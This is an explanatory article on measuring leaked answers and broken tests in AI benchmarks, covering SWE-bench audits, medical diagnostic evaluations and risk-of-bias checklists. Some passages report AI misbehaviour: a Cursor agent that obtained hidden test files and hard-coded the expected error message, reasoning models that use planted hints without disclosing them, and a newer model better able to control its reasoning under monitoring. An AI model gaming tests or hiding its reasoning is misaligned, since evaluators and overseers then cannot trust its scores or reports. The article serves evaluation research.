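OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter looked at the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI had the flagged tasks reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task, which gave 249, or 34.1%.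 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use it.

Both counts treat the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although nobody reviewed them as closely as the flagged ones. The filter seems to have flagged few sound tasks, since "not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any task it flagged. A filter that strict has probably missed some broken tasks. If 10% of the 445 are broken, the engineers' total rises to about 294, or 40%. Adding a hundred random unflagged tasks to the ones the engineers reviewed would have given a rough estimate of how many the filter missed, and would also have shown how readily the engineers call an ordinary task broken.

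It's also unclear whether the broken tasks make scores too high or too low. Many have tests that are too strict or prompts that leave out something the tests require, which can lower scores. But weak tests can raise scores by letting incomplete repairs pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents' review put this at 4.1%.

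The best reported score on these tasks is 80.3%, or about 587 passes, but if 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound. The model must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Even if it passed all 69 with weak tests, at least 36 passes came from tasks where the tests were too strict or the prompt was incomplete or misleading. (With the agents' lower counts, the two minimums are 56 and 26.) A good programmer might be able to solve some of these by guessing correctly what the tests require, but a model that remembers or looks up the published fix would pass them without guessing.

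OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 was relying on memory in the older benchmark. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model mentioned in its reasoning that such a setting was added to the software in about version 4.1. Passing an unfair test can therefore be a sign of contamination, because a model that hasn't seen the fix should usually fail.

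### Retesting only the solutions that passed

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error, where tests accept faulty code. They ran stronger tests on 11,041 repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified, all by the 30 best agents on its leaderboard.

GPT-5 wrote those tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for the parts of the program that affect the repair or depend on it, including lines that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but deliberately faulty repairs that passed the original tests. Whenever one of these also passed the new tests, GPT-5 added another test to catch it.

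In one task, programmers had to change how a program hands a password to a database tool. The tool accepts only text, so the original fix converts the password to text first. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 repairs without the conversion passed. Those repairs failed when the new tests included a password stored as a number.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 repairs, or 19.8%. The agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the leader's fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected repairs and attributed nearly half to faulty logic. Many of the others handled the main case but missed related ones.

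New tests can also be too strict. The researchers inspected the tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks where the tests required details of the original fix, and corrected those tests by hand. Without these 53 tasks, the stronger tests reject 15% of the repairs and the average drop is 11.2 points, so the result doesn't depend on them alone. An earlier method by some of the same researchers had rejected only 105 repairs, for an average drop of 0.7 points, which shows that the number of faulty repairs found depends on how thorough the audit is.

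The retest covered only repairs that had passed, so scores could only fall. A developer who reviews only disagreements introduces the opposite bias. The leading agent passed 394 of 500 tasks on the original tests and 311 (62.2%) on the stronger ones, but OpenAI's audit suggests that some of its 106 original failures were unfair. If the agent had written correct code for all 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty and had failed every one, its true score would be 393 out of 500, or 78.6%, almost the same as its leaderboard score. The real number of unfair failures is surely lower, but to correct the score fully, someone would also have to review a random sample of the failed repairs.

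Yu and colleagues also tried their method on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, drawn only from those that at least one agent had passed. At least one previously accepted repair failed in 97 of them (64.7%), compared with 50.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers conclude that a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests, which seems right. But the two percentages aren't comparable, because the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified include some that no agent passed, and those have no accepted repairs to reject.

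The 64.7% is also far above the 9.4% of tasks in which OpenAI's engineers saw weak tests as the main problem. This is partly because Yu and colleagues count a task if even one accepted repair fails, while OpenAI's engineers counted it only if they considered the task broken. OpenAI's filter probably also contributed. It relied partly on records of failed attempts, and because weak tests produce few failures, it could easily miss them.

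### Why clear cases flatter a test

An unrepresentative set of cases can distort scores even when the answer key is perfect. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978 that a medical test needs a trial on a broad range of both ill and healthy people. Researchers often compare patients whose disease is obvious with healthy volunteers instead, although doctors need the test mainly for the people in between. Advanced disease is easier to detect, which raises the measured sensitivity. Healthy volunteers rarely have another illness that looks similar, which raises the measured specificity.

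A 1999 review of 184 diagnostic studies estimated this effect. Pavlou and colleagues report that the diagnostic odds ratio was three times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies that recruited patients and healthy people separately as in studies that recruited one group and then tested everyone. If a test's true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, tripling the odds ratio would make them both appear to be about 87%. A later review estimated that the odds ratio was 4.9 times as high, but the interval of 0.6 to 37.3 is too wide for the estimate to be of much use.

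Researchers can also unintentionally narrow the range of cases by leaving out difficult ones. One study of emergency doctors using ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg enrolled every eligible patient in turn and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that enrolled patients less systematically reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92% to 100%. Pavlou and colleagues suspect that the less systematic studies excluded complicated patients or unclear scans, though the doctors' skill may also have differed.

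Unclear results can distort AI evaluations too. In studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries, the area under the curve was 0.93 when researchers counted every unreadable result as an error, and 0.96 to 0.99 when they handled such results in other ways, such as leaving them out. An AI evaluator also leaves out unclear results by dropping every question that a model refuses to answer or answers in the wrong format, and those questions are unlikely to be a random selection.

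Benchmark builders often throw out items on which experts disagree. MedReaMM, for example, excluded cases that lacked enough evidence for the diagnosis. Builders may also throw out items that every model can solve, to keep the test challenging. Removing disputed items tends to raise scores and removing easy ones tends to lower them, so one can't say in general whether a benchmark score is higher or lower than performance in use.

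### Microsoft's hard cases and ordinary ones

Comparisons between AI and people also depend on the mix of cases. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the system's results on two sets of cases.

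| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The 36% is for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. Without them, physicians scored 22% on the complex cases.

The system's lead is large on both sets, but it is 14 points smaller on the more typical one. If the scores carried over unchanged to a hospital where one patient in twenty resembled the journal cases and the rest resembled the emergency cases, the system would lead by about 34 points, whereas someone who had seen only the first row of the table would expect 47.

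Physicians did 11 points better on the emergency cases than on the journal cases, while the system did 3 points worse, so the two sets differ in more than difficulty. One explanation is how medical journals select cases. Editors want cases that are hard for doctors, so a collection of them will make doctors look worse than they are in ordinary work. A collection of cases that an earlier AI system got wrong would bias the comparison against the AI system instead.

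Nori and colleagues used consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025, so they couldn't pick the ones that suited their system. This didn't undo the journal's own selection of cases. The cases had also been public for years, so a model might have learned some of the diagnoses in training. For their 2025 version of the study, the researchers set aside the 56 most recent cases, partly to check for this.

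The program that answers questions about the patient has access to the diagnosis and could leak it during the test, but this is a less obvious explanation for the lead. Physicians reviewed 508 of the program's answers in the 2025 study and judged that none gave the diagnosis away. The human doctors got their information from the same program, so a plain hint would have helped them as well as the AI. An AI system may, however, pick up fainter hints than a person does.

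Both comparisons also involve individual physicians, and EconoTimes notes that Microsoft didn't test teams of specialists. In practice, a generalist who met one of the journal's patients would probably refer them to a specialist. Every journal case ends in a diagnosis, so these cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone with nothing much wrong. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which could answer some of these questions.

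### Deleting leaky items changes the mix of cases

Evaluators who discover a leak often delete the affected items and report the score on the rest. This removes the leak but can also distort the score, because the deleted items may have been easier or harder than those that remain.

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 items. It found the answers to 300 of them online and got 285 of those right (95%). It got 515 of the other 700 right (73.6%). Deleting the 300 items lowers the score by 6.4 points, from 80% to 73.6%, but the leak may not account for the whole drop.

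But the leaked questions may have been easier than the rest. Suppose the model would have got 255 of the 300 right without help. Its clean score on the full test is then (255 + 515)/1,000, or 77%, so the leak added only 3 points. We can split the drop into two parts:

- the leak: 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.85) = 3.0 points
- the change in case mix: 0.30 × (0.85 − 0.736) = 3.4 points

If the leaked items were harder than the rest, deleting them would instead understate the leak's effect. If the model could solve only 180 of the 300 without the leak, its clean score would be 69.5%. The leak would have added 10.5 points, but deleting the items would lower the score by only 6.4.

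The same thing happens when evaluators remove faulty items. The 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified all come from the 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently. Deleting the faulty tasks would leave 418 and reduce the share that o3 didn't solve consistently from 28% to 13%. Scores would rise, partly because the tests had become fairer and partly because the benchmark had become easier. An evaluator could separate the two effects by scoring the easy and hard tasks separately and weighting the two scores by each group's original share.

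## How can an evaluator detect and measure a leaked answer?

Suppose a developer tests a model on 400 written cases of emergency patients. The model names the right diagnosis in 300 of them, or 75%, and the developer wants to know how much of that score comes from leaked answers. Answering this takes several checks, because a text search may find leaks the model never used, and deleting text may lower the score for reasons unrelated to a leak. The checks work best in a fixed order, because the early ones identify what the later ones should remove.

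### Trace every input to its author and date

The evaluator first writes down the claim and the decision time, which settle what information would count as a leak. In this invented example, the developer claims that the model can diagnose patients when a doctor first examines them, about half an hour after they arrive. The evaluator should write both down before anyone sees the scores, since a developer who already has a high score can usually think of some claim that it supports.

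The next step is to find out where each part of the case came from, and where the label came from.

| Part of the case | Who wrote it | When | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint, pulse, blood pressure | Triage nurse | On arrival | Keep |
| Past illnesses | Family doctor | Before the visit | Keep |
| Medication list | Hospital doctor | At discharge, five days later | Keep only drugs the patient took before arrival |
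| Correct diagnosis (the label) | The same hospital doctor | At discharge | Withhold, and check what the doctor based it on |

The medication list leaks the answer because it includes drugs that doctors started after they made the diagnosis. A new blood thinner, for example, suggests a clot.

Tracing can uncover leaks that contain no suspicious words, as well as labels built from the inputs. It fails when the records don't preserve the original authors and dates. Zhu and colleagues had this problem when they reconstructed what doctors knew at presentation. They had to take allergies, past illnesses and family history from the discharge summary, and 32% of the reconstructed texts contained a term from the diagnosis. Some of those terms were legitimate because the patients already knew they had a chronic condition.

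### Search for the answer, then test the suspect part alone

A search should cover the answer's name, abbreviations, synonyms and codes, and any treatment that doctors rarely use for anything else. It is quick enough to run on every item and good at finding careless leaks, but it misses hints that nobody thought to include in the search. In the 400 cases, a search for disease names would find nothing in the medication lists.

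When an agent browses the web, the evaluator also has to search the pages it opened for leaked answers, and needs to know how often that search misses one. Wang and colleagues checked their detector on MedQA by having people review only the cases it flagged, which can reveal false alarms but not misses. To find misses, someone should also read a random sample of the unflagged cases.

An evaluator can find hints that a word search overlooks by measuring a partial-input baseline, which is the model's score when it doesn't see the part of the item it should need. Here the evaluator would show the model only the medication list. If the model names the right diagnosis much more often than it does from age and sex alone, the list contains information about the answer. As with hidden questions and images, this doesn't establish that the model relies on the list when it has the whole case. The baseline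 can also miss clues that reveal the answer only in combination.

### Run the same items twice

The evaluator measures the effect on the score by deleting the drugs that doctors started after the patient arrived, then running the same 400 cases again with the same model version, instructions, tools and time limit. With a software agent, the evaluator instead has to block the leak without breaking the scoring. Jain removed each project's history while the agent worked and restored it afterwards so that the tests ran as usual.

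Suppose the two runs give these results:

| | Right with cleaned case | Wrong with cleaned case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with original case | 244 | 56 | 300 |
| Wrong with original case | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Total | 256 | 144 | 400 |

The score falls from 75% to 64%. Only the 68 cases with different results contribute to the difference. If b is the number of cases that the model got right only with the original input, c the number it got right only with the cleaned input, and n the number of cases, then

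inflation = (b − c) / n = (56 − 12) / 400 = 0.110, or 11.0 percentage points.

The approximate 95% confidence interval is

(b − c) / n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

= 0.110 ± 1.96 × √(68 − 44² / 400) / 400

= 0.110 ± 0.039,

which is 7.1 to 14.9 points. If the developer had used a different set of 400 cases for each run, the interval would have been 4.7 to 17.3 points, because one set might have been harder than the other. Even with paired runs, it would take about 1,500 cases to narrow the margin to 2 points, if results changed as often as they do here.

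The formula treats the cases as independent. They wouldn't be if, say, ten cases came from each of 40 publications, because cases from the same publication tend to resemble one another. In that case, the evaluator can draw thousands of random samples of publications, with repeats allowed within each sample, and recalculate the inflation for each one. This method, called a cluster bootstrap, keeps related cases together and usually gives a wider interval.

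The 56 is also not a count of copied answers, because models sometimes change an answer for no obvious reason. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that this happened for about 1% to 5% of questions even when they added nothing that pointed to a different answer. Such changes go in both directions and tend to cancel out in the difference between two scores, but they add to both the 56 and the 12. Running the original cases twice would show how common they are.

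If the score doesn't fall, there may still be a leak, because the model may have memorized the answers in training or the same clue may appear elsewhere in the case.

### Subtract the cost of deleting anything at all

Some of the 11 points may have nothing to do with the leaked drugs. A gap in the case can confuse a model, and a shorter text may give it less information. To measure this, the evaluator makes a third version of each case that keeps the medication list but omits an equally long passage irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the patient's occupation and insurance.

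Suppose the model gets 294 of these control cases right, or 73.5%. The control's loss is 1.5 points, and subtracting it gives the effect of the leak:

(75.0 − 64.0) − (75.0 − 73.5) = 11.0 − 1.5 = 9.5 points.

The original score cancels out, so this equals the control score minus the cleaned score (73.5 − 64.0), and the interval should come from those two runs. If 60 cases were right only in the control run and 22 only in the cleaned run, the formula gives an interval of 5.2 to 13.8 points.

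The control passage should resemble the suspect one as closely as possible. If the suspect passage is a list of drugs, deleting drugs unrelated to the diagnosis is a stricter control than deleting a note about insurance, which contains few medical terms. Ahmed and colleagues used a particularly close match in their study of rare-disease catalogs. Deleting what a patient's case report had contributed to the profile of the correct disease had an estimated effect of 0.792 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.001 for deleting what it had contributed to the profiles of competing diseases.

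A control can't show whether the deleted material was a leak or fair evidence. If the evaluator had deleted the whole medication list, including the drugs that patients took at home, the score would probably have fallen further. An evaluator relying on the control would have attributed the extra loss to the leak.

### Two mistakes to avoid

Evaluators often replace leaked words with a placeholder, but Zhu and colleagues found that this can make the answer easier to guess. Their word classifier identified 49.1% of diagnoses from the original summaries, 49.5% after they deleted the diagnosis terms, and 52.5% after they replaced those terms with a placeholder. The number and position of the placeholders probably showed how often and where the writer had named the diagnosis, and this pattern differs between diseases. Deletion is the safer choice, although the choice made little difference to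 the two language models tested with both methods.

Zhu and colleagues relied on a measure that failed to detect the extra information in their summaries. They trained one classifier on the summaries and another on patients' main complaints, then compared the average probability that each gave to the correct diagnosis. The averages were nearly identical, at 0.192 and 0.190, which suggested that the summaries contained no extra information. But the classifier trained on summaries ranked the correct diagnosis first for 49.1% of patients, compared with 35.7% for the one trained on complaints.

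The two classifiers were calibrated differently, meaning that one's probabilities matched its accuracy more closely than the other's. The summary classifier gave the diagnosis it ranked first an average probability of only 25%, although that diagnosis was right about half the time. After Zhu and colleagues rescaled both sets of probabilities using data from other patients, the averages became 0.352 and 0.221.

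The researchers had chosen the raw probability in advance as the deciding measure, so they still reported the test as failed. They recommend comparing accuracy or using a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster can maximize their score only by giving honest probabilities.

### Plant a wrong answer where the leak was

Deleting a leaked answer doesn't change the result in cases the model would have gotten right anyway, which may include many of the 244 in the example. To find out whether the model relies on the leak even in those cases, the evaluator can replace the leaked answer with a wrong one in the same format and count how often the model gives that wrong answer.

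In the medical example, the evaluator could replace each revealing drug with one that suggests a different, randomly chosen disease. Suppose the model names that disease in 100 of the 400 cases, but in only 8 of the 400 when the evaluator plants no drug. The planted drugs then changed the answer in about (100 − 8) / 400, or 23%, of the cases.

That figure estimates how often the model follows the leak, not how much the leak inflates the score. The estimate may be too low, because a model that works through the case may notice that the planted answer is wrong and ignore it, when it would have accepted a correct one. It may also be too high if the planted drug stands out more than the original did. With a web agent, the evaluator should plant the answer in a private copy of the page, since a false page on the open web could mislead other people.

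In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind on 12 publicly downloadable reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Young took 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, picked one wrong option for each at random, and pointed the models to it in six ways. These included a metadata tag that gave the wrong option as the official answer and a remark that a Stanford professor believed it. An answer counted as influenced only if it matched the planted option and differed from the model's answer without the hint.

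By that measure, the hints influenced between 20.2% of answers (MiniMax-M2.5) and 44.6% (Qwen3.5-27B). Young didn't subtract the changes that would have happened by chance, so these rates are probably a little too high. Without a hint, the models answered 68% to 91% of questions correctly.

### Read the logs without knowing which runs passed

A log of an agent's actions shows which pages it opened and which commands it ran. As in Jain's audit, whoever reads the log shouldn't know whether the run passed, so the evaluator may have to cut the end of the log, where agents often run the tests and comment on the result.

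Logs are especially useful for finding routes to the answer that nobody thought to block. At Cursor, one agent obtained the hidden test files and wrote the exact error message the tests required into its code. Comparing two scores might have shown that something was wrong, but not what the agent had done.

Comparing an agent's answers before and after it finds a leaked answer can also show whether it used the leak. Wang and colleagues compared an agent's provisional answers before and after each step that retrieved a leaked answer. Accuracy rose from 8% to 90% on MedQA (39 steps) and from 8% to 48% on MedXpertQA, the harder exam (25 steps). The study counted a missing answer as wrong, so part of the rise may only mean that the agent had started to answer. This scoring also makes the measure noisy. After steps that turned up only a suspicious link, accuracy on MedQA fell from 48% to 31%.

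Action logs can't be used to detect a leak in the case text itself, because the model reads that text without opening anything. The only written sign that the model used a leaked medication list, for example, would be in its reasoning, and models often don't mention the information they used.

### Do models admit that they used a hint?

Several experiments have added a hint to the input, selected the answers that it changed, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint's influence. In January 2025, Chua and Evans used a remark about a Stanford professor as the hint. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed its influence in 59% of the affected answers, a Gemini reasoning model in 68%, and a Qwen reasoning model in 47%. The highest rate among models without reasoning training was 13%.

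The rates were much lower for other hints. Chua and Evans showed the three reasoning models examples with a black square next to the right answer, then put the square next to one option in a new question. The models disclosed this hint 17% to 35% of the time. When Chua and Evans inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it, the rates were between 0% and 10%.

Young's results also vary with the type of hint. Each row covers 5,976 runs across the 12 models.

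| What the hint claimed about the planted option | Answers it changed | Share with the hint disclosed in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

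The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of the affected answers, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which counted certain keywords as disclosure and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6%. The methods differed most on the professor's remark, where the first gave 53.9% and the second 97.3%, probably because the reasoning can mention the professor without stating that the remark changed the answer.

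Such differences make the results of separate studies hard to compare. In Young's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints that influenced it. An earlier study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found 39% for the same model and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit and the judge more lenient, and that the model may have changed.

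Experiments that use wrong answers as hints may also overstate how often models acknowledge real leaks, which usually contain the right answer. In a study Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, an evaluator who reads their reasoning will miss most of the leaks that raise scores.

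An evaluator can detect more leaks by reading the model's reasoning as well as its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that misleading hints had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. In another 11.8%, it didn't acknowledge the hint in either place. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed about two thirds of the cases. Outside evaluators often see only the final answers because developers have reasons to keep the full reasoning private, such as preventing competitors from training models on it.

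Leaks that arrive through a search tool may be harder still to detect this way. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. When the models tailored their answers to the preference, all 15 were less likely to say so in their reasoning if the information had come from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

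Asking the models to name their sources didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap in undisclosed use for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed use of the user's message rose. Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and estimate how much each answer had been tailored. It reached an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.73, and seeing the reasoning as well as the answer raised this by at most 0.02. The study used preferences, so the rates for leaked answers could differ.

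The newest models may reveal less in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it writes there. OpenAI bases this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so the change may be smaller in an ordinary evaluation. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October and found that none had reported a full set of tests of whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer. Experiments with hints can detect a justification that a model makes up afterwards, but other tests are needed to find reasoning that a model hides in its choice of words.

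An evaluator therefore can't treat the number of runs in which a model discloses using a leaked answer as the number in which it used one. Suppose a model discloses this in 70 of 1,000 runs. The true number would be about 78 at the highest disclosure rate Young found among models and about 176 at the lowest, and it could be far higher if models rarely disclose helpful hints. Although disclosure is good evidence that the model used the leak in that run, its absence is weak evidence that the model didn't.

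### Report both scores

The developer in the example should publish the 75% along with the 64% from the cleaned cases, the 73.5% from the control, and the estimated effect of 9.5 points with its interval. Readers also need to know exactly what the evaluator removed. Those who think some of it was fair evidence can then choose the score that fits their use. Jain likewise advises teams to decide what they want to measure, design the test around it, and describe the setup alongside the results.

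Publishing two scores can't reveal a leak that nobody looked for. The model scored 64% without the drugs that doctors started later, but that score may still be too high if the cases contain other hints or were in its training data.

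## Which study-design checklists would catch a leaked answer?

Evaluators can test for leaks by running a model twice, but readers of a published study usually have only the paper. Medical researchers have written checklists for such readers, with questions about a study's design.

A risk-of-bias tool is a checklist that reviewers use to judge whether a study's design has probably distorted its results. It is easy to confuse with a reporting guideline, a checklist that authors use to make sure their paper describes everything readers need to know.

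A paper can satisfy a reporting guideline and still contain an obvious leak. Suppose it reports that a model predicted death in hospital from billing codes, and that staff finalized those codes after the patient had left or died. That description is accurate, but the model is useless as a forecast. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, states that its checklist is "not a quality appraisal tool". The checklist still helps reviewers, because they can't recognize a late input unless the paper says when that input was recorded.

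### The question that QUADAS dropped

QUADAS is the most widely used risk-of-bias tool for diagnostic studies. Its first version, from 2003, has 14 questions that reviewers answer "yes", "no" or "unclear". Four of the questions, which the University of Bristol lists in full, relate to leaked answers.

| Item | Question, in brief | What it could reveal in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Was the reference standard independent of the index test? | An answer key built from the model's output or input |
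| 10 | Did people interpret the index test without knowing the reference result? | The answer in the model's input |
| 11 | Did people interpret the reference standard without knowing the index test result? | A grader or labeler who had seen the model's output |
| 12 | Did the people interpreting the tests have the same clinical data as in practice? | Input that would not exist at decision time |

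A study can pass item 11 of QUADAS, which covers blinding, and still fail item 7, which covers independence. Kane applied QUADAS to three studies of police officers trained to recognize drug impairment, and all three failed item 7. One of them, a laboratory study in which researchers gave young men drugs at different doses, passed item 11. Hiding the officers' opinions from whoever set the reference result had not been enough to make that result independent of those opinions.

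To prepare a second version of QUADAS, Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues examined 54 reviews, surveyed users and updated their evidence on each source of bias. In *Updating QUADAS*, they listed items 7 and 12 as candidates for removal or clarification, and rated the evidence that incorporation affects measured accuracy as "some", compared with "considerable" for partial verification.

*QUADAS-2*, the 2011 version, drops items 7 and 12. It keeps the two questions on blinding and lets reviewers add their own. Dropping item 7 was understandable because the evidence was too imprecise to show whether incorporation has any effect, but the question may still be necessary.

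Blinding doesn't fully replace independence, especially in AI evaluations. In the autism datasets that Ben Ammar and Karamti audited, a fixed rule turned questionnaire answers into labels. Because nobody had to interpret the answers, a reviewer could reasonably conclude that blinding was not a problem. But a reviewer who counted the model's input as part of the index test would still have answered "no" to item 7.

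The guidance for *QUADAS-2* also suggests that reviewers may omit the question about blinding the test's interpreter if the index test is objective. This makes sense for a laboratory machine that measures a protein in blood, but a language model can use a diagnosis that appears in its input text. A reviewer who considers the model objective because it is a computer program might omit the question that best fits this leak.

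### What changed in QUADAS-3

The University of Bristol recommends QUADAS-3, published in February 2026, as the current version of QUADAS. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) explain in *QUADAS-3* that reviewers define their question, describe an ideal trial to answer it, draw a flow diagram and choose which accuracy figures to assess. They then judge each figure's risk of bias and its relevance to their question before making an overall judgment.

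The checklist covers risk of bias in four domains: Participants, Index Test, Target Condition and Analysis. Strict incorporation fits best under Target Condition, which covers how researchers decide who has the condition. An answer that reaches the model's input fits better under Index Test.

Under *QUADAS-2*, reviewers rated a study as a whole, but now they rate each estimate separately. Jain's study of software agents shows why this is useful. It gives each model one score with open access to published fixes and another in a sealed environment. As evidence that a model can repair new bugs, the open score has a high risk of bias and the sealed score a lower one, so a single rating for the study would be wrong about at least one of them.

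*Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* notes that reviewers may need to make several assessments of a study that covers several conditions or settings. It also describes QUADAS-C, a 2021 extension for studies that compare tests, such as two models or a model and a doctor. Its extra questions include whether the same patients received all the tests or were randomly assigned to them, and whether people interpreted each test without knowing the other's result. Current guidance recommends using QUADAS-C alongside QUADAS-3.

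### An ideal trial for SWE-bench Pro

The ideal test accuracy trial is the study reviewers would design if cost and practicality didn't matter. They use it to judge how far a real study falls short. The next table sketches an ideal trial for the claim that a software agent can repair new bugs, and compares it with SWE-bench Pro.

| Domain | Ideal trial | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Every bug that users report in the chosen projects after a set date, tested before anyone has fixed it | Bugs that programmers had already fixed in public |
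| Index test | The agent gets the user's own report, the project's current files and history, and the open web | Experts write the task description after seeing the fix, and an agent in the original environment can find the fix |
| Target condition | A separate team writes tests without seeing the agent's repair, and makes sure that they accept any correct solution | Tests come from the published fix, and some reject other correct repairs |
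| Analysis | Every report counts, including those on which the agent crashes or runs out of time | Every task counts, including the roughly 30% that OpenAI considers broken |

The ideal trial doesn't need a sealed environment, because nobody has published the fix yet. The agent can use documentation, forums and old commits as a programmer would. This trial would also avoid the main uncertainty in Jain's sealed score, which is how much of the drop came from blocking legitimate help.

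A practical drawback of the trial is that the same bugs no longer work as a test of the next model once the maintainers publish their repairs. Scores from different months would come from different bugs, so a higher score might only mean that the newer bugs were easier. An evaluator could reduce this problem by testing several models on each new batch at the same time, including at least one older model for comparison.

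The trial is useful to a reviewer even if nobody runs it, because each difference between the two columns is a possible source of bias to look for in the paper. But the method depends on what the reviewer includes. A reviewer who describes the ideal index test as "the agent receives the repository" may never think about what the repository's history contains.

### Checklists for prediction models

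Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, updated the main risk-of-bias tool for medical prediction models, replacing a version from 2019. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Four of the evaluation questions matter most here:

- **2.3:** Did people assess the predictors, meaning the model's inputs, without knowing the outcome?
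- **2.4:** Were the inputs available at the time when the model was meant to be used?
- **3.3:** Did people assess the outcome without using or knowing the inputs?
- **4.5:** If the researchers split their data into training and test sets, is there evidence that they avoided data leakage?

The word "using" in 3.3 covers leaks that blinding doesn't prevent. Labels calculated from a questionnaire fail this question if the model's inputs include the same questionnaire answers, even though nobody looked at those answers.

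Question 4.5 can mislead readers because the tool defines "data leakage" as only development data getting into the evaluation, which is close to what AI researchers call training contamination. Under that definition, it isn't data leakage when a model reads the diagnosis in a patient's file. A reviewer has to notice that problem under question 2.3 or 2.4, where the word "leakage" doesn't appear.

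A "no" to one question doesn't automatically mean a high risk of bias. Reviewers decide how much it matters, which is sensible for minor lapses, but two teams can spot the same leak and rate it differently.

TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline with 27 main items, replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. Item 9b covers how and when researchers measured each input, and anything they did to keep the people measuring it from knowing the outcome. Item 8c covers blinding of the people who assess the outcome. Item 6c covers the treatments patients received, which can also give away a diagnosis. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, adapts the guideline to language models.

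STARD-AI, also from 2025, is the counterpart for studies of diagnostic accuracy. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it adds to the older STARD guideline an emphasis on where a dataset came from and how it was annotated and processed. A good description of a dataset's origin would reveal that a benchmark's cases came from discharge summaries, but a reviewer would still have to recognize why that matters.

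### Lists that deal with leakage or benchmarks directly

Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy sorts leakage into eight types. Four are failures to separate training data from test data, one is the use of inputs the model should not have, and three concern test data that don't suit the claim, for example because they come from an earlier period than the training data. REFORMS, a checklist they and others published in 2024 for authors in any science that uses machine learning, has a section on leakage.

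CLEAR-RD, the audit method that Ben Ammar and Karamti published in June 2026, applies when a fixed rule produces the labels. In the first of its five stages, the auditor identifies the rule, compares its results with the labels in a table, and prepares versions of the data without the score and without any of the inputs the rule uses. The second stage measures how well models do on each version. The third and fourth cover the reliability of the predicted probabilities, the consequences of errors, and differences between groups of patients. In the last stage, the auditor states what the label represents and which independent diagnosis would be needed to validate the model.

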